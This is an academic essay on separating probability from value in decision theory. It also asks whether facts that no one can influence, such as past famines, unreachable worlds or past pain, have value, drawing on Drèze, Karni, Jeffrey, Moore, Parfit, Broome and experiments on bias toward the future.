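The sailor faces three possible states but has only two actions. If the chance of a storm is 0.5, the probabilities of the states are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for sailing alone and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for sailing with the crew. These two lists are enough to compare the two kinds of damage, but not to compare a storm with no storm, because the sailor can't influence whether a storm occurs.

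Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, say that identification is only partial when the set of possible probabilities has too few dimensions, and suggest filling the gap by asking people about hypothetical choices. In a later version, they described the condition as the person's belief that she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that this isn't enough. Suppose a ship's mast may stay up, fall to port or fall to starboard. The crew can change the probability of all three states, but port and starboard are always equally likely. If each has probability *p*, an observer could instead assign *p*/2 to port and 3*p*/2 to starboard, then multiply the values in those states by 2 and by 2/3, and every choice would stay the same for any *p*. To separate two states, the person has to be able to shift probability from one to the other.

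### New information about a fixed fact

Even if nobody can change a fact, information about it can partly replace influence in separating how likely the fact is from how much it matters. In Drèze's example, the weather office will report tomorrow whether the storm is heading north, across the sailor's route, or west, away from it. The sailor accepts the office's estimate that the two reports are equally likely. Suppose he is indifferent between the $300-or-$100 package if the report says north and $600 if it says west. Counting a dollar after minor damage as 1, the package is worth 300 to him in either kind of storm. Since the reports are equally likely, the $600 must also be worth 300 to him, so a dollar is worth half as much to him in calm weather as after minor damage.

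After a report of a storm heading north, his probabilities would be (0, 0.6, 0.4) if he sailed alone and (0, 0.8, 0.2) with the crew. After a report that it was heading west, they would be (1, 0, 0). These three lists are linearly independent, so the observer can identify all the scale factors and probabilities. In this simple case, the weather office has more or less supplied the probability of the storm, because its report settles which way the storm is heading.

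Tsakas's method works with less conclusive information. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. The drug has no side effects, so once she knows whether he recovers, she doesn't care which he received. The treatment can then serve as a proxy, an uncertain fact that is connected to his recovery but doesn't matter to her in itself. An observer can offer her bets on the treatment that apply only if he recovers, and others that apply only if he doesn't. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had.

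Suppose her bets show that she would be 60 per cent confident he had the drug if he recovered, and 20 per cent confident if he did not. If *r* is her probability that he recovers, 0.6*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) must equal 0.5, her overall probability that he had the drug, so *r* is 0.75. Her probability that he would recover on the placebo is 0.4 × 0.75/0.5, or 0.6. That is also her probability that he would recover without the trial, so she thought he had a 40 per cent chance of staying paralysed. Her attitude to the insurance shows that a dollar is worth six times as much to her if he recovers.

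The method works even if she has no influence over the outcome, and Tsakas points out that it also applies to facts that are already settled. It assumes that she has no separate stake in the treatment, which is more plausible than assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers. But the bets must eventually pay out, and Drèze requires that people be able to check objectively whether an event happened. A historian could bet on a medieval death toll if an unopened archive might settle it, but no one could collect on a bet about a galaxy from which no signal will reach us.

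Information doesn't reveal constant terms. A corollary in Drèze says that, with enough information and a single action, these terms are fixed up to one constant common to all states, but it is hard to see how choices could fix them. If the sailor has only one action, adding 1,000 to the value of everything that happens in a storm raises the expected utility of all his strategies equally, whatever he learns before choosing his bets. His bets after a forecast can reveal how much a dollar is worth to him in a storm, but not how bad he thinks it is that there is a storm.

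### Actions that have a value of their own

An observer can use influence to work out the constant terms only if they know how the person feels about the action itself. In his early work, Drèze assumed that the actions were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but the sailor may enjoy company. If company is worth 2 units to him, paying 3 for the crew shows only that losing the mast is more than 10 units worse than minor damage. If he would instead pay 4 to avoid company, paying 3 for the crew shows that the difference is more than 70. An observer who has no idea whether the sailor likes company learns nothing about the constant terms.

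The scale factors are safer. In the question about the package, the sailor had an even chance of company whichever answer he gave, so his feelings about company cancelled out.

The forecast can help here too. Suppose that after hearing the storm was heading west, he would pay up to 2 for a crew just for their company, since they could not make him any safer. If he would pay up to 8 after hearing that it was heading north, the extra 6 is for cutting the probability of losing the mast from 0.4 to 0.2, so losing the mast is 6/0.2 = 30 units worse than minor damage. This assumes that he enjoys company as much in a storm as in calm weather. These prices don't show how much worse a storm is than no storm, because he can't change the probability of the storm.

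Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, lets the observer see a person's actions as well as her bets, and allows actions to have a value of their own. For example, she might diet to reduce her risk of a heart attack and buy life insurance, which is in effect a bet on her health. Karni shows that even a complete ranking of such combinations of actions and bets doesn't determine her probabilities. They are determined once she receives new information and updates them by Bayes' rule.

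Suppose the diet would make illness impossible, and without it she has an even chance of falling ill. On a rival account, her probability of illness without the diet is 0.75, and everything that happens to her in illness is worth a third as much as we thought. This account matches all her choices if it also doubles the total value of every option without the diet. She then gets a test result that is four times as likely if she is going to fall ill as if she is not. On the original account, her probability of illness without the diet rises to 0.8, and to match her choices the rival account would now have to multiply those totals by 2.6. But Bayes' rule changes only the probabilities, so the multiplier stays at 2. The rival account therefore undervalues every option without the diet by about 23 per cent, and will wrongly predict some of her choices between dieting and not dieting.

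Karni's proof requires news that changes this correction differently for two actions. If a fact has the same probability whatever the decision-maker does, the correction is the same for every action, and the proof doesn't apply. For such facts, the observer has to rely on a proxy or on information whose odds are already known.

Baccelli also has a more philosophical objection to using influence. The probabilities that the method recovers describe what a person thinks will happen if she takes a given action, so they mix her beliefs about the world with her beliefs about her own power. The sailor's 0.1 depends on how strong he thinks the storm is and on how useful he thinks a crew would be. Another sailor who wants to know about the storm needs only the first sailor's belief about its strength, and there may be no way to extract that belief if nobody can see what the first sailor does to protect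 the mast. Baccelli concludes that Drèze and Karni have replaced one identification problem with another.

The objection is weaker when the actions are visible. Another sailor who plans to go alone can use the 0.2. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) also derives a unique prior probability from people's plans for responding to information. However, Baccelli notes that in a closely related 2011 paper, the probabilities that don't depend on actions are those of the signals people receive, not of the events they can influence. When no one can influence a fact, the two kinds of belief don't get mixed up, but influence can't help identify the fact's probability either. Drèze and Rustichini say their approach is "of no use" for things like the weather.

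### People who plan for the worst

Everything so far assumes that people maximise expected utility. Some people are unsure which probabilities to use, and rate each option by its expected utility under the least favourable probabilities they consider possible, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. The least favourable probabilities can differ between options, even though the person has no influence over the facts. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli shows that this variation can separate how likely a fact is from how much it matters, just as influence can, if it produces as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states.

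A cautious person's choices can even reveal constant terms, the values that no option changes. Suppose a famine may have happened on a distant planet, and the background is worth −100 if it did and 0 if it didn't. She thinks the probability of the famine is between 0.2 and 0.6, and she judges each option by the probability in that range that makes it worst. The first option adds 10 units of good if the famine happened, and the second adds 10 if it didn't. Because the famine is the worse state, she uses 0.6 for both. The first option is then worth 0.6 × −90, or −54, and the second is worth −60 + 4, or −56, so she takes the first. If the background had been worth −100 without the famine and 0 with it, she would have used 0.2. The options would then have been worth −78 and −72, and she would have taken the second.

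Her choice reveals which state she thinks is worse, although she cannot affect it and value is a simple sum. Larger bets would show how much worse she thinks it is. Once the prize for the famine state exceeds 100, that state is no longer worse, so she switches to the other end of her range.

Baccelli's result depends on excluding utilities that vary with both the state and the option. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2018) describes dependence on the option as an extra dimension along which infinitely many accounts can fit the same preferences. The famine example also requires the person to include the distant planet in her total. If she plans for the worst only among the things she can affect, her choices reveal nothing about the famine.

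### Jeffrey's theory of desirability

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) starts from a different kind of evidence, which is how a person ranks propositions. An act is a proposition that the person can make true. The ranking also includes propositions that no act can make true or false, such as "fewer people died in the famine than historians think". A person who ranks this above its negation would prefer to learn that it was true.

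The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it might be true, weighted by their probabilities. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, then

des(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*) × des(*A*) + *P*(*B*) × des(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

The constant term no longer cancels, because she is comparing a world where more people died with one where fewer did, rather than two options within the same world. Her probabilities also affect the ranking, because the desirability of "*A* or *B*" lies between those of *A* and *B*, closer to that of whichever is more probable.

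But even a complete ranking of this kind doesn't fully separate probability from value. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, which takes its name from Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, replaces both at once:

*P′*(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × [*c* × des(*X*) + *d*]

des′(*X*) = [*a* × des(*X*) + *b*] / [*c* × des(*X*) + *d*]

The ranking stays the same if *ad* − *bc* is positive, *c* × des(*X*) + *d* is positive for every proposition with non-zero probability, and the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the news that few people died and the news that many died are equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Let *a* = *d* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5.

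| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people died | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Many people died | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one person thinks the good news and the bad news are equally likely, and that the bad news is as bad as the good news is good. Another thinks the good news is three times as likely as the bad news, but that the bad news is three times as bad as the good news is good. They would rank every piece of news in the same order.

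Jeffrey's theory leaves much less freedom than bets do. An observer of bets can change the probability of each state separately and add a different constant to each. In Jeffrey's theory, once we fix the zero and unit of desirability, only the number *c* remains open. Two equally desirable propositions always keep the same relative probability. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0, because any other value would make some probabilities negative, and the probabilities are therefore unique.

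The drawback of Jeffrey's approach is that it relies on preferences about news, which are not choices. Baccelli places Jeffrey in an introspective tradition, outside the project of inferring beliefs from behaviour. If someone says she hopes few people died and is wrong about her own feelings, she loses nothing, whereas she would lose money on a bad bet.

However, news about an uncontrollable fact can affect the choices of someone who follows evidential decision theory. In the smoking example, smoking gave a pleasure worth 10 but was evidence that raised the probability of cancer by 0.6. If such a person gives up smoking for that reason, she must assign cancer a value below −10/0.6, or about −17. The observer can infer this only if they already know which decision theory she follows.

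### How much of the first claim survives

These results support the first claim for constant terms if the person maximises expected utility, values the background separately and gives a fact the same probability whatever she does. An observer then cannot learn from her choices how good or bad she thinks the fact is in itself, even with new information. But the claim is too strong about probability, because an observer can sometimes recover the probability of a settled fact with a suitable proxy.

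Whether a number that can't be recovered from someone's decisions is meaningless depends on what one thinks beliefs and values are. Tsakas assumes that people have actual beliefs, so the paralysed man's wife has a definite opinion about his chances, even if her insurance decision doesn't reveal it. But if probabilities and utilities are only whatever numbers fit the formula, and the insurance decision is all there is to describe, then 10 and 40 per cent are equally good descriptions.

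Either way, an arbitrary number can cause trouble later. In an example from Karni, a boat owner hires a skipper for a race between three boats and wants him to train the crew hard. The owner thinks that hard training raises the boat's chance of winning from 3/12 to 8/12, and assumes that the skipper agrees. But the skipper's probabilities are different, and he cares about winning for its own sake, which makes money worth more to him if he wins. The owner is wrong about both, but his errors cancel out, so he predicts the skipper's choices correctly and offers him a contract that works. When one of the other boats withdraws, the owner updates the wrong probabilities and offers a new contract. Karni shows that the skipper may accept it and train the crew only lightly.

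## Whether a fact has value when no choice depends on it

A person's choices may never show how bad she thinks a medieval famine was. Whether there is any truth about how bad it was is another question. The strongest reading of the first claim is that there is no such truth, because no choice now depends on the famine. Philosophers have approached this question by imagining worlds that nobody can see or change, and by asking what it means to call something good.

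### Two worlds nobody will see

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick held that no one would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. G. E. Moore replied in the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did consider it rational, and he asked readers to compare two worlds. One is as beautiful as they can imagine, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and he thought we would do well to produce it rather than the other if we could.

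He claimed only that unseen beauty has some value of its own, which was all his argument needed. He thought that in any real choice, some effect on conscious beings would matter more. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter, he calls the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects by far the most valuable things we know.

Moore's example has no spectators, but it still includes a choice, since he asks which world we ought to produce. He admits that nobody is likely ever to face that choice. But someone who thinks a thing has value only if a choice could depend on it can accept his verdict, because the example supplies an imaginary choice. To test this view, we would have to add that nobody could bring about either world, and then ask whether one would still be better.

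Sidgwick's position does not support the boldest reading either. He thought that beauty and knowledge were worth seeking only for the sake of happiness or the excellence of human existence, but happiness and suffering can still matter where nobody can affect them. If the ugly world contained starving people whom no outsider could ever reach, Sidgwick could agree with Moore that it was worse than one where the same people had enough to eat. He even mentions a good that no one can increase, God's existence. He observes that people call it good, but that theologians generally avoid saying we have a duty to improve it. Sidgwick excludes it from the ends that people should pursue without denying that it is good.

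Moore could offer little argument to a reader who compared the two worlds and saw no difference in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that he took claims about what is intrinsically good to be self-evident, and thought that arguing for them from other claims was a sign of confusion. Readers also have to picture the filth to compare the worlds, so their judgment may partly reflect disgust at what they are picturing.

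### The divided world

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, imagines a world whose population consists of two groups of equal size that cannot affect each other. Neither group knows the other exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. The numbers show how well off people are in two possible states of this world.

| State | One half | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
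| Unequal | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Equal | 140 | 140 | 140 |

People are better off on average in the unequal state, but someone may still think it worse because of the inequality. The effects of inequality can't be the reason, because neither group envies or dominates the other, and equality would not create fellow feeling between people who don't know of each other. Anyone who thinks the inequality makes this state worse must therefore think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit calls this the telic view. It naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so on this view it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are today.

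On the deontic view, people should sometimes aim for equality, usually because unequal treatment is unjust, not because equality makes the outcome better. Injustice in this sense involves wrongdoing. Since nobody deliberately created or maintained the gap between the two groups, it is not unjust, and a deontic egalitarian has no reason to call the unequal state worse. Parfit quotes John Rawls as saying that if a situation is unalterable, "the question of justice does not arise".

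It matters whether anyone could have changed the situation at the time. Suppose a medieval lord seized his tenants' grain and feasted while they starved. Nobody can change that now, but the lord could have left them the grain, so a deontic egalitarian can still condemn what he did.

| Inequality | Telic view | Deontic view |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups that cannot know of each other | Bad | Not unjust |
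| In inborn talents that no one could have distributed differently | Bad, according to many who hold the view | Not unjust, and regrettable only for its effects |
| Between the lord and his tenants | Bad | Unjust, because he could have left them the grain |

If the telic view is right, the gap between the groups can also matter to their choices. Suppose the group at 200 can raise itself to 210. Doing so widens the gap if the other group is at 100 but narrows it if the other group is at 300. Value is not separable on this view, so the welfare of people nobody can reach may affect whether a local change is an improvement, as with the ancient Egyptians.

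The telic view faces what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. Suppose a natural disaster reduces the welfare of the better-off half from 200 to 100, which removes the inequality. On the telic view, this change must be good in one respect, although it harms half the people and benefits no one. A telic egalitarian can say that the loss of welfare far outweighs the gain in equality, but has to maintain that there was some gain, which many people find absurd.

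Parfit mentions another reason to prefer the equal state, which is special concern for people who are worse off. For example, if a life at welfare *x* counts as −1,000/*x*, lives at 100, 140 and 200 count as −10, about −7.1 and −5. The equal state is then better, because it averages about −7.1 and the unequal state averages −7.5. The disaster makes nothing better on this scale, since each life that falls from 200 to 100 goes from −5 to −10. Someone can therefore think the unequal state is worse without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. But on this explanation, too, facts that nobody in the divided world knows about have value.

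The deontic view is only about equality, so someone who holds it can still think hunger is bad in itself, including the hunger of people on an undiscovered continent. She would have to treat every kind of value the same way to reach the boldest reading, and conclude that an earthquake nobody could have predicted or prevented was not bad at all.

### Value as a reason to respond

A better case for tying value to practice starts from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 account of goodness, on which to be good is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond in certain ways. If a holiday resort is pleasant, that is a reason to visit it or recommend it to a friend, and its goodness is not an additional reason. Scanlon's account is close to fitting attitude theories, on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of favouring (International Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2013).

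Someone might use an account of this kind to argue for the boldest reading:

1. A fact has value only if it gives someone a reason to respond to it.
2. The only responses that count are choices, such as promoting the fact or preventing it.
3. Nobody has a reason to do something impossible.
4. A fact that no one can influence therefore has no value.

Scanlon's account supports the first step but not the second. Fitting attitude theorists don't usually restrict responses to choices either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* quotes A. C. Ewing, who in 1948 included dislike and disapproval, as well as avoidance, among the attitudes that could define badness.

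Bykvist's *No good fit* (2009) argues that these theories fail even with a wider range of attitudes. His examples are "solitary goods", good states of affairs that rule out anyone favouring them. Orsi's *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* sets out the argument one attitude at a time.

| Way of favouring something | Solitary good | Why the attitude cannot be fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally bringing it about | Happy egrets, but no past, present or future agents | Whoever brought it about would be an agent |
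| Pursuing it or being disposed to choose it | The same | It is not fitting to pursue what no one could bring about |
| Taking pleasure in it, where this requires it to be real | Happy egrets, but no one who takes pleasure in anything | The pleasure would rule out the state |
| Taking pleasure in it while believing that it is real | Happy egrets, but no past, present or future believers | Holding the belief would make it false |

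If the egrets' happiness is good whether or not anyone can favour it, being good can't consist in being a fitting object of any of these attitudes.

Orsi replies that people can also respond to what they merely imagine, as they do when they read fiction. A person can contemplate the egrets with pleasure while knowing that she isn't part of their world. She can imagine a world with egrets and no believers, even though a belief that there are egrets and no believers would be false if anyone held it, because a belief is about the world the believer lives in.

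Jonathan Dancy's example is the sudden death of someone without friends or relatives, far from any possible help. Even if nobody in that world has any reason to respond, a reader can fittingly be distressed at the thought of the death. Orsi rejects the alternative answer that people there would have had reason to grieve if they had known, because a death that others knew about would no longer be solitary in the relevant sense, and so would be a different example.

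Most uncontrollable facts are easier to respond to than the one about the egrets. A historian can believe that a famine happened and regret it. Someone who doesn't know how life is going in a distant galaxy can hope that it is going well, and anyone can admire the courage of a person who died a thousand years ago. These responses can't change the facts, but they are not self-defeating. If they count, then on Scanlon's account the famine can be bad because people have reason to regret it. Anyone who wants to keep the second step would have to deny that regret is ever a response to how bad the past was, however useful it may be for preventing future famines.

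The strength of a fitting response is harder to use as a measure of how good or bad something is, because it can depend on how close we are to the thing. Bykvist calls this the distance problem. It seems fitting to be more upset by 100 actual deaths yesterday than by 101 merely possible ones, although 101 deaths would be worse. Parents can reasonably be more pleased by their own child's happiness than by another child's. If the strength of the fitting response determined the degree of value, bad events would become less bad as they receded into the past.

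Orsi's solution is to ask what response would be fitting behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides who one is, what time it is and which world is actual. Bykvist objects that nobody can be ignorant in this way about unhappy egrets in a world without contemplators, since anyone who contemplates them knows that the egrets' world isn't the actual one. Any statement about what response to them would be fitting behind the veil is then automatically true, because its condition is impossible, and so the theory implies that the unhappy egrets are good. Orsi answers that the veil only requires people to disregard certain facts when they decide which response is fitting, not to forget them.

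But she also has to know which facts to disregard. She should presumably ignore the date of a famine and consider how many people starved, and the obvious reason is that only the number affects how bad the famine was. That reason relies on a judgement of value that the theory was supposed to explain. Bykvist mentions an old complaint that fitting attitude theories are circular, and a version of it seems to apply to the veil.

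Hurtig (2019) raises a further difficulty. If the actual world contained happy egrets and no agents, the good would be actual, but anyone who could favour it would be merely possible. A defender of the theory would have to explain how a merely possible person could favour something in the actual world. Hurtig does not consider this objection decisive. Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, argue that value and fittingness have different explanations. Whether regret is a fitting response to a famine depends partly on what regret is like, but the suffering seems enough to explain why the famine was bad. If they are right, our reasons for regret may be good evidence that the famine was bad without being what its badness consists in.

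### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Economists usually begin with preferences rather than reasons. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives a definition often found in their books, on which a person prefers A to B if, given the choice, she would choose A. This leaves a puzzle about what Broome calls nonpractical preferences, which are between alternatives she could never choose between.

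Broome had argued in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that these preferences matter to a dispute about rationality. A Humean, in his sense, believes that no preference is irrational on its own. The philosopher David Hume thought it was not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates a rule called transitivity.

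Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument, which concerns a man named Maurice. Given a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. His preferences seem to form a circle, but Maurice says that there are two ways of staying home. If he turns down mountaineering to stay home, he will look like a coward, and if he turns down Rome, he won't. His preferences then have a consistent order, from best to worst:

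1. Staying home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering

Anyone whose preferences form a circle could use the same defence. If people may divide one alternative into two whenever they like, they can always remove the circle, and transitivity will never rule out any set of choices.

Maurice's defence also commits him to preferring one way of staying home to the other. He could never choose between them, because each is defined partly by what he turned down. If he is indifferent between them, his preferences are inconsistent. So whether his actual choices are consistent depends on a preference that no choice could reveal.

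Broome suggests that rationality might require Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying home unless the difference between them makes a preference rational. A Humean can't accept this rule, because it would make a single preference irrational by itself. But Broome argues that without some such rule, a moderate Humean must permit every possible pattern of practical preferences. He concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

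James Dreier thinks that moderate Humeans can ask Maurice about his nonpractical preferences. If he would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering, his choices make sense. If he just hasn't noticed the circle in his choices, they don't. Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she feels homesick in Rome only if she could have stayed home. Nothing suggests that she would rather stay home than go mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. But the defence of her choices still relies on a nonpractical preference. She would rather visit Rome having turned down mountaineering than visit Rome having turned down a week at home.

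An imaginary choice can't give Maurice's preference its content, because if we offered him a choice between the two ways of staying home, neither would be what he had described. But his reaction to news might give it content. Suppose he remembers nothing about last week except that he stayed home. If he would be relieved to learn that he had turned down Rome rather than mountaineering, he has the kind of preference that Jeffrey's theory of desirability uses. A Humean can treat his relief as a feeling that needs no justification. But if Maurice asks whether it is justified, he will have to consider whether looking like a coward is bad, which is a question about which alternative is better. According to an abstract in Broome's *Publications to 5 July 2023*, the core kind of preference is a comparative desire, and reasoning with such preferences is hard to distinguish from reasoning with beliefs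 about what is better.

If nonpractical preferences depend on judgements about what is better, unreasonable judgements can make them unreasonable, and it is hard to maintain that no preference is irrational on its own. Humeans who appeal to feelings instead avoid this result, but they must admit that Maurice's choices are consistent only if he has certain feelings about alternatives he could never choose between. Mamou defends moderate Humeans differently, by arguing that decision theory presupposes a description of the alternatives that captures everything relevant to the person, and so cannot settle whether Maurice's description is legitimate. An extreme Humean can dismiss nonpractical preferences as meaningless, but only because she thinks no pattern of preferences is irrational.

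Broome's argument supports the value of uncontrollable facts only indirectly, because Maurice can choose each way of staying home on some occasion, whereas nobody today can choose anything about a medieval famine. The famine is an easier case in another respect, because it makes sense to imagine someone with the power to reduce the number of deaths, and most people would want that person to use it. The economists' definition therefore gives meaning to the preference that fewer people had died. The definition fails only if the alternatives include the fact that nobody could have changed the number of deaths.

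### Keeping the judgement apart from the decision

What someone should do can differ from what is better, even when their choice affects the outcome. Broome imagines a valley where a flood will soon ruin the farmers on one side of a river and make those on the other side rich. The government could build works to prevent the flood and tax the farmers to pay for them. Suppose ruin is worth 0 to a farmer, modest prosperity 60 and great wealth 100. Every farmer gets 60 if the works are built, compared with an average of 50 if they aren't. But each farmer is 80 per cent confident that the flood will hit the other side, so each expects 80 without the works, and all of them oppose building. Broome considers the works better, but he is inclined to think that the government shouldn't build them, because everyone is against them. If the government recorded only its decision, later readers might conclude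 that it had considered the flood the better outcome.

Someone making a decision should therefore record her judgement about a fact's value separately from its effect on the decision, and name the theory of value that the judgement presupposes. For a choice about famine relief today, part of the record might look like this:

| Fact | Judgement | Theory it presupposes | Effect of that value on the choice |
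|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering in a medieval famine | Very bad | Suffering is bad in itself, or gives people reason to regret it | None if value is separable |
| Inequality between us and an unreachable civilisation | Bad | Telic egalitarianism | Depends on whether relief would widen or narrow the gap |
| The same inequality | Not unjust | Deontic egalitarianism | None |
| Beauty on a lifeless, unreachable planet | Slightly good | Moore's view that beauty needs no observer | None if value is separable |

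The two entries for inequality show why the record should include the theory behind a judgement. With it, a colleague who disagrees can tell whether the dispute is about the facts or about what makes an outcome bad.

If she has no opinion about a fact's value, she should leave the entry blank rather than write 0. A zero would mean the fact was neither good nor bad. To defend a zero for the famine, she would need a theory on which people's suffering stops being bad once nobody can do anything about it.

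## Checking whether a low weight only reflects lack of control

A person filling in that record may give a fact a low weight instead of a zero because she thinks it matters little. But she may only have got used to caring less about things she can't change, in which case the weight reflects her situation rather than the fact's importance. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two reasons in people's attitudes to their own past pain, the uncontrollable fact they have studied most closely.

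### Bias toward the future

Most people would rather have a painful experience behind them and a pleasant one ahead of them. Philosophers call this bias toward the future. Parfit's best-known example, from 1984, takes place in a hospital where patients must stay awake through a very painful operation and then take a drug that makes them forget it. You wake up unsure whether you have had yours. The nurse remembers only that you either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Parfit would hope to learn that the ten hours were over, although this would mean nine more hours of pain in his life, and he thought most people would agree.

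Anyone who shares this hope gives an hour of past pain less than a tenth of the weight of an hour of future pain. Before either operation, the same person would have picked the shorter one, and she changes her mind overnight without learning anything new about how much either would hurt.

The drug matters because remembering pain can be unpleasant too. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which most adults preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future if they would never remember the ten. If their memories were about to return, they had no clear preference. Someone who seems to care about her past pain may therefore care mostly about having to remember it.

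One explanation of the bias is that people discount past pain because they can do nothing about it. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020) separate two versions of this idea in *Future bias in action*. Evolution may have made people indifferent to past pain directly, much as it made grass, which has little food value for humans, taste bad to them. Neither reaction would depend on a belief about nutrition or control. Alternatively, people may discount whatever they believe they can't affect. If so, they should care more about a past pain once they believe they can change it. A rival explanation is that past events seem to be receding while future ones seem to be approaching. A past pain would still seem to be receding even if someone could change it, so this explanation predicts that believing they can change it won't make people care more.

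Lack of control may not fully explain a low weight, because people don't seem to care much less about a future pain when they learn that it is inevitable.

### The Predictors experiment

To test these explanations, Latham and colleagues needed a story in which people could change their own past. Participants imagined that aliens called the Predictors had abducted them and given them so many painful electric shocks that they lost count. The aliens would repair all the physical and psychological damage before releasing them, but would not alter their memories.

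In half of the versions, the aliens offered one final shock. They had already predicted the answer, and one of them would travel a week back in time to report it. A captive who accepted the final shock would have received 10,000 shocks beforehand, while one who refused would have received 10,001 or 10,100, depending on the version. In the other half, the aliens had randomly assigned each captive to one of two schedules, with the same numbers of shocks as in the first half, and participants could only say which schedule they preferred.

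The researchers also asked some participants what they would choose or hope for, and others which choice or schedule was better. Each participant saw one of the eight resulting versions. Answers ran from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers meant a stronger preference for avoiding the future shock.

The researchers recruited 1,462 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded 142 who did not answer the questions and 577 who failed a comprehension check, which left 743.

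| Question | Past shocks that one future shock would replace | Could they affect the past? | Against the future shock | For the future shock | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 1 | No | 83.7% | 4.7% | 5.66 |
| Which is better? | 1 | Yes | 64.9% | 24.5% | 4.78 |
| Which is better? | 100 | No | 66.3% | 28.6% | 4.48 |
| Which is better? | 100 | Yes | 40.2% | 53.3% | 3.49 |
| What would you choose or hope for? | 1 | No | 76.2% | 8.8% | 5.43 |
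| What would you choose or hope for? | 1 | Yes | 60.2% | 35.9% | 4.42 |
| What would you choose or hope for? | 100 | No | 69.0% | 26.0% | 4.73 |
| What would you choose or hope for? | 100 | Yes | 60.0% | 36.7% | 4.31 |

The mean score was 5.07 when people could only state a preference and 4.25 when they could affect the past. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so people seem to give past pain more weight when they can change it. Raising the number of past shocks at stake from 1 to 100 also lowered the mean by the same amount, so at least some people discount past pain without ignoring it.

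More people favoured the future shock than opposed it in only one version, where it would prevent 100 past shocks. In that version, 53.3 per cent judged it better to accept. Chance could easily explain a majority that small, although the mean of 3.49 was significantly below neutral. When asked what they would actually do, 60 per cent said they would refuse. Taken at face value, their answers give a past shock less than a hundredth of the weight of a future one, even though they could prevent the past one. Latham and colleagues suspect that many people see the case for treating past and future pain alike, but still dread the pain to come.

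Someone who weighted past and future shocks equally would answer 4 when the totals were equal and close to 1 when accepting would save 99 shocks overall, for an average of about 2.5. By this rough measure, having control removed about a third of people's usual bias.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers excluded almost half their recruits, mostly for wrongly answering one question about the number of shocks. That question was different in the versions with a choice, so the people who passed may have differed too. The story is also very strange, so some participants may not have fully believed that they could change the past. In that case, the experiment would understate the effect of control. Others may have reasoned, like people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that the earlier shocks were over whatever they chose. They would then refuse the final shock even if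 they gave past pain its full weight.

Having a choice also makes people responsible for the result, which may affect their answers separately from control. It would help to test the reverse, whether people care less about future pain they can't prevent. Latham and colleagues recommend this test, but their experiment did not include it.

### Later evidence about control

Later experiments also suggest that people weigh events differently when they think of themselves as agents. According to the review *Bias Towards the Future*, Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton found in 2022 that people were less biased towards the future when they were more inclined to think of themselves as "placing" events in the past or future.

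The design of a questionnaire can affect which preferences people report. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) discusses two experiments about an astronaut whose ship serves bland meals every day except one, when it serves the meal the astronaut most dislikes. In one experiment, participants used a slider to agree or disagree with a statement about when they would prefer the disliked meal to be, and most wanted it to be in the past. In the other, the slider ran from yesterday to tomorrow, and most wanted the meal to be in the future.

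The proposed explanation is that the second slider looks like a timeline, so people feel they are choosing when the meal will come. They then prefer tomorrow because something might still make a future meal less bad. For instance, the astronaut could save some of today's bland food. The 2021 study found no evidence that people were thinking of particular tricks like this, but it did find support for the idea that people generally treat bad future events as open to improvement.

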